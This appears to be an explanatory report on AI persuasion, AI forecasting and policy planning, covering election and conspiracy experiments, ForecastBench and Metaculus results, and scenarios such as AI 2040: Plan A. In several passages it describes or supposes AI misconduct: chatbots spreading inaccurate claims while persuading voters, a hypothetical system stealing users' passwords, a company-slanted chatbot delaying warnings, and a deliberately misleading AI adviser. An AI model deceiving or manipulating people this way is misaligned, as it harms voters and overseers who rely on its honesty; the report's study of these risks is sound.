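In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts. A commentary quoted in Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) suggests that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in the models' knowledge. Two campaigns could therefore use the same model equally honestly and still mislead voters to different degrees.

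### Against expert humans

These experiments did not show whether a skilled person would have done as well. Hackenburg, Wagner and their co-authors tested this in 2025 and 2026 with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were texting a human or an AI. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who chose the issues, had paid time to prepare, and could win up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion |
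|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This reduced the AI's lead but did not eliminate it. The lead over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made the AI write about 50 words at a time and take a minute and a half over each message, as the debaters did. It also made fewer factual claims under these limits, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37.

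So the AI's advantage is mostly that it can say more. This also makes it hard to resist, because participants couldn't tell true claims from false ones. Their sense that their partner had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with how many of the partner's claims were false.

### Correcting false beliefs

The same ability can bring people closer to the truth. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against each person's evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker reviewed a sample of the model's claims and found none false.

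AI can persuade some conspiracy theorists with arguments, although people had long thought that argument didn't work on them. Perhaps few of them had met anyone who knew their theory in detail and had the patience to go through it. Waldron describes a later study in which the AI's arguments worked even when people thought they were talking to a human expert, so trust in AI doesn't explain the result.

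Costello then led a test of the opposite case. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that models told to promote a conspiracy theory raised belief in it about as much, on average, as models told to debunk one lowered it. But debunking was more likely to change people's minds by a very large amount, and it had about three times as large an effect on what they were willing to post on social media. At least one model refused most requests to promote a conspiracy theory, though a propagandist would pick a model that agrees.

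### What "AI Epistemic Risks" adds

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a review with 30 authors, collects the evidence for three ways AI could damage a society's ability to form accurate beliefs: persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading (letting a machine do one's thinking), and feedback loops. It concludes that AI could also be an unprecedented means of improving that ability, but that this won't happen by default. Hackenburg, Lin, Costello and Rand co-wrote the review, so it is not an independent check on their experiments.

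The evidence for the three mechanisms differs a great deal in strength.

- **Persuasion.** Large randomised experiments show that AI can change opinions in conversation. That it will radicalise many people or escalate conflicts is a reasonable fear, but experiments of this kind can't settle it.
- **Offloading.** People plainly do hand over mental work to AI. It is less clear that their abilities decline as a result. If heavy users reason worse, that may be because people who find reasoning difficult use AI more. Some experiments avoid this problem. In a Turkish high school, pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot later did 17% worse in an exam without it than pupils who had never had it. But this shows that they learned less, which is different from losing a skill they already had, and nobody knows whether the same applies to judging the news.
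- **Feedback loops.** Yang and his co-authors think that loops between people and AI already make ideas more alike, and that they may also split society into groups with separate facts. The first claim has some support. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 19 studies by de Rooij and Biskjaer, which found that AI use had a small but statistically significant homogenising effect. Another study found sudden drops in the diversity of what people wrote to GPT models after new versions came out, though in some periods diversity rose. The split into separate groups remains a conjecture.

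The authors also expect the mechanisms to strengthen one another. For example, someone who has stopped checking claims is easier to persuade. This is plausible, but showing it would require following the same people for years, and a comparison group unaffected by AI may become hard to find. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that AI influences how people behave before anyone records that behaviour as "human" data, so filtering machine-written text out of a dataset wouldn't restore an AI-free baseline. It calls the long-run consequences unknown.

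### From a survey to an election

The survey scale measures how warmly people feel about a candidate or how much they agree with a policy, so a shift of 10 points doesn't mean that a party gains 10% of the vote. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 still votes the same way. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* notes that the chatbots in Lin's experiments seldom changed how people planned to vote.

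The effects also fade. In the 2025 British experiments, about 40% of the shift remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and their co-authors contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Getting people to act can also take different strategies from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was very effective at changing their opinions, yet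 it raised signing the least of the eight strategies. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed with the petition. A campaign might therefore gain more by getting its own supporters to vote than by converting its opponents.

The biggest obstacle is probably getting voters' attention. The researchers paid people to take part, and few voters will spend 14 minutes arguing with a party's chatbot unpaid. Suppose 10 million people vote, a campaign gets 3% of them into a long conversation, and one in 20 of those switches sides. Those 15,000 switches would move the margin by 30,000 votes, or 0.3 percentage points, because each takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. This could decide a very close election. If the conversations took place months before the election and the switches faded as fast as opinions did in the follow-up, the margin would move by less than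 0.05 points. If both parties did the same thing, much of the effect would cancel out.

Surveys may understate the effect. A campaign has to find an audience for its chatbot, but hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics. A slight slant in one of these could reach the same person hundreds of times, with no rival to answer it. Hackenburg and his co-authors don't know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and no experiment has yet followed people through an entire campaign.

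Even a change in public opinion may not change policy. Parliaments often ignore majority opinion on issues that don't decide votes, and officials may never learn of a change that polls don't detect. Lobbying a few hundred legislators and their staff might change a law more cheaply than persuading millions of voters. But these experiments tested members of the public, and legislators with expert advisers and a party line to follow might be harder to persuade.

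### Warning the public about AI

In nearcasts and similar plans, public information stays roughly as it is today. Suppose a government learns in 2029 that a widely used AI system has been copying passwords from its users' computers, and wants people to stop using the system by that evening.

Reaching people would be harder than when most of them watched the same news bulletin. Television would still help, and most phones can receive emergency alerts. But many people would first hear about the warning in a social media feed, where a rumour that the government had made it up might spread faster than the warning. Others would ask a chatbot, which might call the warning a hoax if it relied on its training data, because that data would not include an event from that morning. The government could reduce this risk by publishing the warning in a form that search systems can find and verify, and by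 testing in advance how the main chatbots respond to such a warning.

People would also have to believe the warning. Many are already suspicious of both news and AI, and they disagree about whether AI is good. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* reports a survey in which 37.5% of respondents expected broadly negative economic effects from AI, 33.5% expected mostly positive ones, and the rest were sceptical or unsure. A warning could easily sound like an argument for one side. Realistic fake videos of ministers would give people another reason to doubt genuine footage.

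The government could use a persuasive chatbot of its own, and the experiments suggest that this might work, at least for a while. They also suggest that explaining the danger may change what people think without changing what they do. In the petition experiment, helping people plan when and how to act produced more signatures than giving them facts about the issue. So the warning should probably begin with how to switch the system off. But a chatbot that can convince the public of a true warning can also convince it of a false one. If citizens can't tell the difference, they have good reason to resist official persuasion even when the government is right. A short notice with evidence that outside experts can check may convince fewer people on the first day, but it doesn't use up trust that the government will need for the next warning.

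Dependence on a few companies may be the hardest problem, because one of them may have built the system in question, and its chatbot would then be answering millions of questions about whether the company had done something dangerous. Without making the chatbot lie, the company could keep many people from acting in time by instructing it to "present both sides". Hackenburg, Wagner and their co-authors point out that even when everyone has equal access to persuasive AI, its suppliers still have power because they decide which positions their models will argue for. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) also lists the concentration of authority in model providers among the ways AI can weaken democratic institutions. Asking a rival company's chatbot gives only some protection, because models from different companies share some errors.

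A law could require every chatbot to pass on official warnings. That would stop a company from withholding warnings to protect itself, but it would also let the government insert its messages into the tool that people use to check what the government tells them. A narrower rule could require chatbots to show the text of an emergency notice and link to it, while leaving them free to report that experts dispute it. Public broadcasters and independent laboratories could also confirm or reject a warning within hours, if they had access to the evidence and didn't rely on the suspect model to analyse it.

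## AI forecasting and advice for decision-makers

A government deciding whether to warn the public about an AI system would first want to know how likely the danger is. AI can now estimate many probabilities about as accurately as the best human forecasters, at least for events in the coming months. Each estimate takes minutes and costs a few dollars, so a minister could have one before every important decision, though it is much less certain that the decisions would get better.

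### How an AI forecasting system works

An AI forecasting system usually consists of ordinary language models inside a program that runs them through a long research process. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlines the roughly five-step method of Cassi AI, whose system led the institute's ranking in July 2026.

1. A user asks a question with a clear answer and a deadline. "Will colds become less common?" is too vague, because it could refer to the number of colds or the number of people who catch one.
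2. The system breaks the question into smaller ones, such as how many viruses cause colds, and writes search queries for them.
3. It collects up-to-date pages and discards the old or irrelevant ones.
4. Several models each estimate a probability from this evidence.
5. Another language model compares their reasoning and settles on a final probability. A simpler system might take the median, so estimates of 4%, 6%, 7%, 8% and 20% would give 7%.

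Scott Alexander tried a similar system from the company FutureSearch and described the result on Astral Codex Ten in July 2026. He asked it whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, and estimated a 7% chance, with 212 sources. A rival system, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human expert gave 5–10%. The agreement is encouraging, but the two systems may have read the same pages. Combining estimates also helps less when they share errors, as with the ten agents on one model that were equivalent to only 1.4 independent forecasters.

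### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

B = (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a system gives an 80% chance that a rival state will restrict chip exports by March. If the state does, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it doesn't, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

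Forecasters get their best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the same forecaster says 90% to sound more decisive, the expected score rises to 0.25, the same as for a forecast of 50%.

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, measures accuracy on an index where guessing scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for a small group of people who predicted events unusually well, typically score 68.9. The best AI systems scored 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and language models without special tuning just over 61. Even the highest of these scores is closer to guessing than to perfect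 foresight. Harford's examples fit the formula 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the Brier score, so 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097. Someone who gave a 68.9% probability to every event on a list would get this score if all the events happened.

### AI against the best humans

In September 2026, AI systems took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, AFP reported. No AI had won it before. In July, Metaculus forecasters had given a bot a 15% chance of winning that season, according to Alexander.

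Winning the Cup doesn't prove that AI is better than people at forecasting. When a bot came eighth in 2025, Ben Wilson, an engineer at Metaculus, gave several reasons for caution, reported in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). The contest had only 60 questions, and most entrants were amateurs. Entrants earned points for coverage as well as accuracy, which favours bots that can answer every question.

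Metaculus runs a stricter comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the professionals' lead in each round.

| Round | Professionals' lead (points per question) |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
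| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The points come from a logarithmic score. The professionals would lead by about 20 points if they gave a 55% probability to events that happened and the bots gave 45%. A lead of 0.26 corresponds to roughly 50.1% against 50%. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than 90% of the time, so the summer result is a tie.

The best human forecasters may still be slightly ahead, since four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Choosing good bots also matters, because a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

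AI matched superforecasters on ForecastBench in July, but the superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the institute that runs the benchmark has to adjust for how hard each set was. It planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn. On some questions, ForecastBench also shows forecasters the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than they would have by copying that price, and none demonstrably did better. AI may therefore add little where a busy market already exists, though there is rarely one for the questions a minister faces.

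Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because much of what happens depends on chance and people are already near the limit of how accurate forecasts can be. The results so far fit that prediction. Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian version of an article from The Economist, says the key question is whether such a limit exists. Alexander expects the answer to be fairly clear within a year.

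Even if AI never forecasts better than humans, it will let more people afford forecasts. A team of superforecasters can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the superforecaster de Neufville (2026) estimates that AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week. He doubted in 2025 that AI could compete, but he now works with Preseen, whose agent read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board for one Cup question.

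### What the questions leave out

Tournaments need questions that someone can settle within months. Many of the questions that matter most in the decisive period are of other kinds.

A forecasting system can greatly underestimate the risk of rare catastrophes and still score well. Suppose 100 possible disasters each have an independent 1% chance of happening this year. One system correctly forecasts 1% for each, and another forecasts 0.1%. There is a 37% chance that none of the disasters happens, in which case the second system gets the better score. On average, the second system's Brier score is worse by only 0.000081 points per question. But a government using its forecasts to decide how much to spend on prevention would underestimate each risk by a factor of ten.

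Forecasts about vague concepts are hard to score. A minister may want to know whether the civil service is losing its judgement. A forecaster can instead predict how many court cases the government will lose next year. That number is measurable, but it may depend more on the judges than on the quality of civil servants' decisions.

Decision-makers also need more than a probability to decide what to do. De Neufville points out that they need to know why something is likely and what would make it less so. Working that out takes conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens. In Alexander (2026), *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, experts at the Forecasting Research Institute said that AI had done significantly worse on these about a year earlier, and they thought it still trailed the best superforecasters.

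Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead decision-makers. Suppose an AI system forecasts that a serious AI accident is more likely if the government brings in emergency rules. The rules might not be the cause, since governments tend to bring in emergency rules when they already see signs of danger. To find out what effect the rules would have, the system has to compare cases that have the same warning signs and differ only in whether the government brings in the rules. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team to work through but manageable for AI.

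Nobody can rerun the real world to check such an answer. The institute is therefore testing AI on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

A developer who wants to improve a system now can't wait ten years to find out whether its long-range forecasts were right. Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), suggested training models only on old text and asking them about later events. This "past-casting" is difficult, partly because websites update old articles, which can reveal what happened later.

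Time Portal, a commercial product described in Le Monde Informatique's *Trois cofondateurs de xAI lancent Epochal, une start-up spécialisée dans l'IA prédictive* (2026), deals with part of the problem by giving AI agents a web archive covering almost thirty years. A user can ask an agent to predict, as of 31 December 1995, whether a computer will beat a chess champion. But the archive controls only what the agent looks up, and a model trained on recent text may already have learned that Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

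Forecasters have also done badly on AI itself. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. In November, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, but Alexander writes that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. A planner who wants to know when the decisive period will begin therefore can't rely on forecasters' good record on other subjects.

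### Tools for foresight and agreement

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) urged early development of forecasting systems, along with tools for negotiating agreements and checking that the parties keep them. Building inspection tools even a few months sooner could matter if they then arrive before the dangerous capabilities that a treaty has to restrain. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) described many such tools, and warned that the ones people actually build might look quite different.

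| Tool | What it would do | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambient superforecasting | Give a probability as good as a superforecaster's, as easily as a web search | Partly exists, as a paid service |
| Scenario planning on tap | Let people explore the likely results of different plans | Early commercial products |
| Automated OSINT (open-source intelligence) | Give everyone professional-grade analysis of public information | AI agents do parts of it |
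| Automated negotiation | Find a deal from each side's confidential aims | Sketch |
| Confidential monitoring and verification | Check that parties keep an agreement without exposing their secrets | Sketch |
| Structured transparency | Let citizens check on an institution without seeing sensitive data | Sketch |

The company Principle makes one of the scenario products. According to Tech.eu's *Principle wants companies to stop predicting the future — and start simulating it* (2026), the product tests hundreds of possible outcomes, from competitors' moves to geopolitical shocks. A simulation can cover many outcomes and still miss the ones that matter, and it is harder to score than a forecast.

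Automated negotiation might help two AI companies agree on how long to delay their next models. Suppose the first would accept a delay of up to eight months, and the second thinks anything under five is pointless. Neither wants to reveal its limit, because the other would push towards it. Each tells a neutral AI its limit in confidence, and the AI proposes six months. A human mediator could do the same, but an AI could also compare thousands of possible deals that combine different delays, chip limits and inspection rules.

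The companies could still lie to the mediator to get better terms. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own limit, no procedure can in general guarantee every deal that would benefit both. AI can't remove that problem, but it may be able to check some of what each side tells it.

An AI inspector could verify the delay by reading each company's computing records and reporting only whether the company had kept its promise. Neither company would see the other's designs. But both would have to trust the inspector, and someone would still have to check that the records were genuine and that there were no hidden data centres, which is physical work that a better language model would not replace.

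### From an accurate forecast to a better decision

Suppose an accurate AI system estimates a 30% chance that thieves will steal a powerful model's weights this year, or 5% if the company first spends three months on security. For the forecast to lead to action, someone must see it, believe it, want to act on it and have the power to do so. If each of these four conditions has a 70% chance of being met, independently of the others, the forecast leads to action only 24% of the time. Greater accuracy raises that figure only if it makes one of the conditions more likely to be met.

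AI helps decision-makers most by making forecasts and advice cheaper to get. But an office that isn't allowed to put secret information into an outside company's system can't use that system for its most important questions. Finnveden expected working with governments to involve so much friction that developers might do better to improve their tools elsewhere first.

Decision-makers can trust forecasts too little or too much. In late 2021 and early 2022, American and British intelligence agencies warned that Russia would invade Ukraine. Several European governments doubted them, partly because they remembered the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. Trusting too much can mean accepting a number because a machine produced it. Alexander expects people to accept "11%" from an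 AI even if they would dismiss the same figure from a human expert as falsely precise.

He also gave an example of how hard it is to accept an unwelcome forecast. He asked two systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing AI down, with verification of data centres. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. His movement was putting money and effort into such a treaty, and he decided the question was probably not one the systems were good at. Given their record on AI, he may be right, but a minister could use the same argument to dismiss any forecast that threatens a favourite policy.

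The third step, incentive, is perhaps the hardest. A company that delays its model for three months will certainly lose sales, even though the theft may never happen. An official who asks for a forecast creates a record that critics can use later. Alexander notes that governments already adopt policies that no expert honestly supports, and asks why one more expert should change that.

Decision-makers may lack the authority to act on a forecast even when everyone agrees. A security adviser may believe the 30% forecast but be unable to order a private company to do anything. If new rules are needed, they still have to go through consultation and be signed, and a quick forecast does not shorten that process.

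There is little evidence on whether officials act on forecasts. Alexander reports that politicians are hard to persuade and only a few institutions have used human superforecasters, and then only for a few very important questions. Finnveden thinks professions felt little pressure to adopt forecasting methods because the methods help, but not enough for an outsider who uses them to easily beat an experienced professional who doesn't. He expects AI forecasting to spread more easily, because people already measure AI with numbers and its advantage over human experts will keep growing.

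Some organisations are making AI forecasts easy to compare. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows forecasts by Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch next to those of experts and the Metaculus community, and includes the AI systems' reasoning. Readers can see where the AI and human forecasts differ before the outcomes are known.

People who are given a ready-made forecast can also miss the benefits of producing one. A commenter on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* with experience of scenario planning argued that much of its value comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future. Many British civil servants are trained in such methods, and a department that can buy scenarios may stop paying for the training. Harford makes a similar point and mentions research by Tetlock and others that found taking part in forecasting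 tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.

### Who gets the tools and what they do with them

Finnveden argues that this matters because most of the danger of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors". Few powerful people want AI to take over, but he thinks many underestimate the risk. His estimate of the chance of a takeover would more than halve if people had well-calibrated beliefs about the risk.

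Finnveden worried about who would get good AI advice first. AI companies will have the strongest models before anyone else. If a company can predict how a regulator will respond to each of its moves and the regulator can't do the same, the company can choose moves that avoid penalties. He therefore wanted companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful tools at about the same time, so that they could check one another.

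Finance gives an early idea of how much a lead in AI forecasting is worth. In *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, Roberts (2026) found that a system from the start-up Samaya beat analysts' estimates of company earnings 40 times out of 50. Luck alone would very rarely produce that result, but companies tend to report slightly higher earnings than analysts expect, so a program that guessed a little above the analysts might also have done well. Another founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. He didn't expect to repeat it, because his AI had already made the easy profits and rivals with similar systems had arrived. An early lead may last longer in politics than in markets, because someone can use it to win office or change the rules.

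Tools for cooperation also help people collude. An officer who wants to stage a coup has to find out which colleagues would join, and each conversation risks exposure. A confidential AI that could match willing plotters without revealing anyone else would remove most of that risk. Forethought acknowledged in 2025 that coordination tools could help small cliques gain and keep power. It also warned that tools for making binding commitments could help people extort others with credible threats, or commit humanity to a choice before it knew enough to choose well.

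Suppliers can also shape advice. A company that sells forecasts to a government and also sells AI models has a stake in what it forecasts about AI regulation. It can influence the advice without falsifying anything by choosing which risks the system examines by default. Finnveden suggested banning payments that make an AI favour the payer. He also wanted independent evaluators to test whether an AI contradicts itself when talking to different audiences, and whether people answer questions about a subject better or worse after discussing it with the AI.

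### When building is easy and trusting is hard

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that building AI tools for forecasting and advice will soon no longer be the main difficulty. Models were too weak a few years ago, but many useful tools are now possible, and the main obstacle is that few people have worked on them. As AI takes over research and software development, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build a strong tool quickly. The remaining difficulties will be getting people to trust the right tools and making sure the tools are accurate on questions where nobody can easily check the answers.

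The risk of misplaced trust depends on the tool. Forecasting tools are the easiest to check, because their predictions can eventually be compared with what happened, and a good system can build up a track record. For tools that track misinformation, the main danger is what Forethought calls trust lock-in, in which a mediocre early product gains users, its popularity makes it look trustworthy, and it recommends itself over better rivals. When AI does philosophy or clarifies concepts, even experts may not be able to tell a true answer from a satisfying one, so training it on people's approval could make it persuasive rather than correct. Using a second AI to judge the answers doesn't solve this, because someone still has to know whether its judgments are right.

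People already choose doctors and lawyers whose work they can't check, relying on reputation and professional bodies. This works tolerably well, but those institutions took generations to develop, and AI tools may arrive within a few years. A good record can also mislead, because being right about next month's elections doesn't show that a system can predict the effects, over ten years, of handing a ministry's work to AI. This matters for plans that include AI advisers, such as *AI 2040: Plan A*.

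Finnveden proposed an experiment to test whether people would notice that an AI adviser was misleading them. Researchers would choose forecasting questions whose answers will be known within a year, and one team would make an AI adviser as subtly misleading as possible. If the people it advises don't notice and make terrible forecasts, they should assume that a deceptive AI could also mislead them about longer-term questions, whose answers will come too late to correct them.

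He also saw reason to set up the checks early, because people are more willing to support a strong method for finding the truth while they still expect it to agree with them. Rival parties might therefore accept a common test of AI advisers now but reject it once they know the results. He wanted organisations with different political loyalties to do the checking, or even to train their own systems and see whether the answers converge. Forethought adds that a small non-profit that can't afford to build a leading system can still contribute by publishing how well each company's system performs, which costs much less.

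## How plans built on today's institutions go wrong, and the alternatives

A planner who assumes that institutions will stay as they are can expect too little or too much of them. Someone drafting an AI treaty in 2026 might leave out inspections of every large data centre because no government has enough inspectors to read the records. If AI can read them by 2030, the treaty will be weaker than it needed to be. Someone else might rely on a national agency to stop dangerous models because it has the experts to do so today. If those experts have left by 2030, the agency won't be able to carry out its legal duty.

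Being more cautious doesn't correct both mistakes. The treaty needs bolder rules, while the agency needs a backup.

### One review in three worlds

Suppose a developer must send a government agency a safety report on each new model. The agency then has 90 days to examine it before release. Staff spend 30 days reading the report and asking for missing data, 30 days testing the model, and 30 days hearing the developer's answers and getting a decision signed.

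Having an agency review a developer's report on each major model could work reasonably well with today's institutions. If the developer releases a major model every six months, the agency finishes one review before the next report arrives. The staff may miss things and the developer will complain about the delay, but the staff have roughly enough time to do the work.

Now suppose the agency has AI analysts that cut the reading and testing from 60 days to five, and the developer, which uses AI even more, releases a new version every week. The hearing and the signature still take 30 days, so a review takes 35 days and about five versions are under review at any time. If the law requires the full 90 days, about 13 are under review, and an update that fixes a security hole must wait as long as one that adds a dangerous ability.

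The agency could exempt small updates from review, but it would need to account for their combined effect. If each weekly update raises a model's score on a hacking test by 2%, the score is 29% higher after 13 weeks, even though no single update looks important. The exemption should therefore depend on how much a version differs from the last one the agency fully reviewed. The agency could also have its AI analysts check every version within a day and pass the doubtful ones to people, or begin testing a model while the developer is still training it. A planner who allowed 90 days for people to read a report would probably overlook these options.

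In another future, the agency has lost its specialists and takes its advice from the developer's model. Reviews might take a single day, which would make the agency look more efficient. Suppose the developer has already used the model to look for dangerous flaws and missed ten. Independent reviewers who catch 70% of such flaws would find seven of them. If the agency asks the same model, the model will probably overlook the same ten. The agency's staff might still find about three if they catch 31%, as people did with the hard errors in the experiment on emissions figures. This could happen even if the developer is honest, but the developer could also train the model to describe the company's safety measures favourably.

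A minister can't tell from faster reviews whether an agency has become better or merely dependent on AI, because reviews get faster either way. An outside body could find out by planting known flaws in some reports and counting how many the agency catches.

### The case for keeping institutions fixed

A planner who assumes institutions will not change can write a specific plan. It can name the office that receives the safety report and the official who signs the decision, and both can rehearse. Critics can also find mistakes in a specific plan more easily. But if five institutions could each improve, worsen or stay the same, there are 243 combinations, which is too many to plan for separately. A single plan vague enough to fit all of them may not help much in any.

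The other argument is about leverage, meaning how much difference one person's work makes. Vaintrob and her co-authors at Forethought describe this argument but reject it. It applies Karnofsky's point about early arrival to their silent path, where one person's work would matter more because few people will have prepared. Conditions there would also be fairly predictable, because they would resemble the present. On this argument, a planner could reasonably give the silent path more weight than its probability alone would justify.

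The three writers argue that the other paths also offer leverage, because only people alive before the first big change can shape it, while later planners can work on the changes that follow. By then, more people will probably be paying attention to AI, and AI may do so much of the research that anything written in 2026 adds little. Early changes are also easier to predict than late ones.

This reply shows that leverage exists on every path, but not that it is equal. On the silent path, the intelligence explosion is the first big change, so the same reasoning favours preparing for it now. The writers do not think it clearly wrong to concentrate on that path. Their better argument is that people may be able to influence the order of events. If the silent path is likely but not certain, a funder could try to bring about a different path by speeding up tools for coordination.

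Their priorities differ a lot between the paths:

- On the silent path, they would prepare to automate safety research and perhaps to coordinate a slowdown, and leave most other problems for a world that has superintelligent help.
- With a turbocharged economy, they would work on technical and legal rules for AI agents about as able as people, and on keeping power balanced and liberal governments relevant.
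- If epistemics change first, they would lay the groundwork for ambitious coordination and look for ways to measure which AI tools deserve trust. They would put less effort into plans that depend on the particular ways in which societies make collective decisions today.

The 90-day review is a sensible project on the silent path, but it is one of the plans they would put less effort into if epistemics change first.

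### An illustrative choice

Suppose a planner can write either a tailored plan, which fits present institutions closely, or a flexible one. A simple calculation with invented values shows how much the choice between them depends on the probability that institutions will change.

| | Institutions stay the same | Institutions change |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored plan | 10 | 2 |
| Flexible plan | 6 | 6 |

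Let p be the probability that institutions stay the same. The tailored plan is worth 10p + 2(1 − p) on average, and the flexible plan is worth 6. The two are equal when p is 50%.

To include leverage, suppose the planner's work matters twice as much if institutions stay the same. The tailored plan gains 4 points in an unchanged world and loses 4 in a changed one. If p is the probability that institutions stay the same, the plan breaks even when 2 × 4p = 4(1 − p), so p is one third. If the work mattered three times as much, p would be a quarter. A planner can therefore be right to plan for present institutions even while thinking they will probably change.

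But a tailored plan can also do harm. If the agency relies on the developer's model, its approval may reassure people about a dangerous system, leaving the public less safe than with no review. If the tailored plan is worth −4 in a changed world instead of 2, the break-even point rises to 71%, or to 56% if unchanged worlds count double.

The evidence on timing doesn't settle the choice between a tailored plan and a flexible one. Suppose institutions have an 80% chance of staying much the same if transformative AI arrives in 2028, but only a 20% chance if it arrives in 2035. If the two dates are equally likely, the overall chance that institutions stay much the same, p, is 50%, which is the break-even point in the simple version. Forecasters disagree about the dates, as Ord stressed, so it would be strange if every organisation made the same choice. A group that already works closely with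 a regulator could write the tailored plan while others write flexible ones.

### Plan A and its AI advisers

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year story in which institutions change for the better. The group calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

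In one scenario, AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028, and the United States then proposes a deal with China. Each country lets the other inspect the data centres that hold its AI chips, so that neither can secretly train a more powerful system than the deal allows. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explained on Astral Codex Ten that the two governments expect to find about 98.5% of existing chips. Companies keep building stronger AI until the mid-2030s, when it is about as able as the best human experts. They then stop for several years while those systems work on alignment and most of the world's other problems.

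Alexander expected people to ask why politicians would make so many good decisions in those years. The authors' answer is AI advice. They hope that today's forecasting tools will grow into many kinds of advisers that voters, politicians and journalists consult. Trustworthy AI could then convince people that a recommended policy would go well and that the alternatives would be disastrous.

Most of this help would come too late for the deal, which the governments in the story have to negotiate around 2029, several years before expert-level AI exists. Institutions much like today's would therefore have to take the hardest political step, with whatever tools they have by then.

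For AI advisers to create political will, even in the 2030s, several other things have to happen first:

- Somebody has to build advisers that are good at judging policies. Finnveden wrote in Forethought's essay on AI for epistemics that he could easily imagine AI companies using their systems almost exclusively for other work, such as technical research. He therefore wanted companies and governments to see early what AI advice could do, so that they would start investing.
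- Governments need access to advisers as good as those inside AI companies. The AI Futures Project wants to limit the gap between the models that companies use internally and those that everyone else can use, a proposal that even the critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* praises.
- People who disagree politically have to trust the same advice, or at least different advisers that reach the same conclusion. Chinese leaders are unlikely to accept an American model's opinion that they should open their data centres.
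- The advisers have to favour the policy. The forecasting systems that Alexander asked about a treaty like this one thought it very unlikely. That isn't advice against trying, but a busy politician could easily take it that way.

Such advisers could persuade people to support bad policies as well as good ones. One proposed remedy is a heavy tax on AI persuasion, but *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* acknowledges that the people proposing it don't love the idea and would like somebody to improve it.

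### Will and capacity

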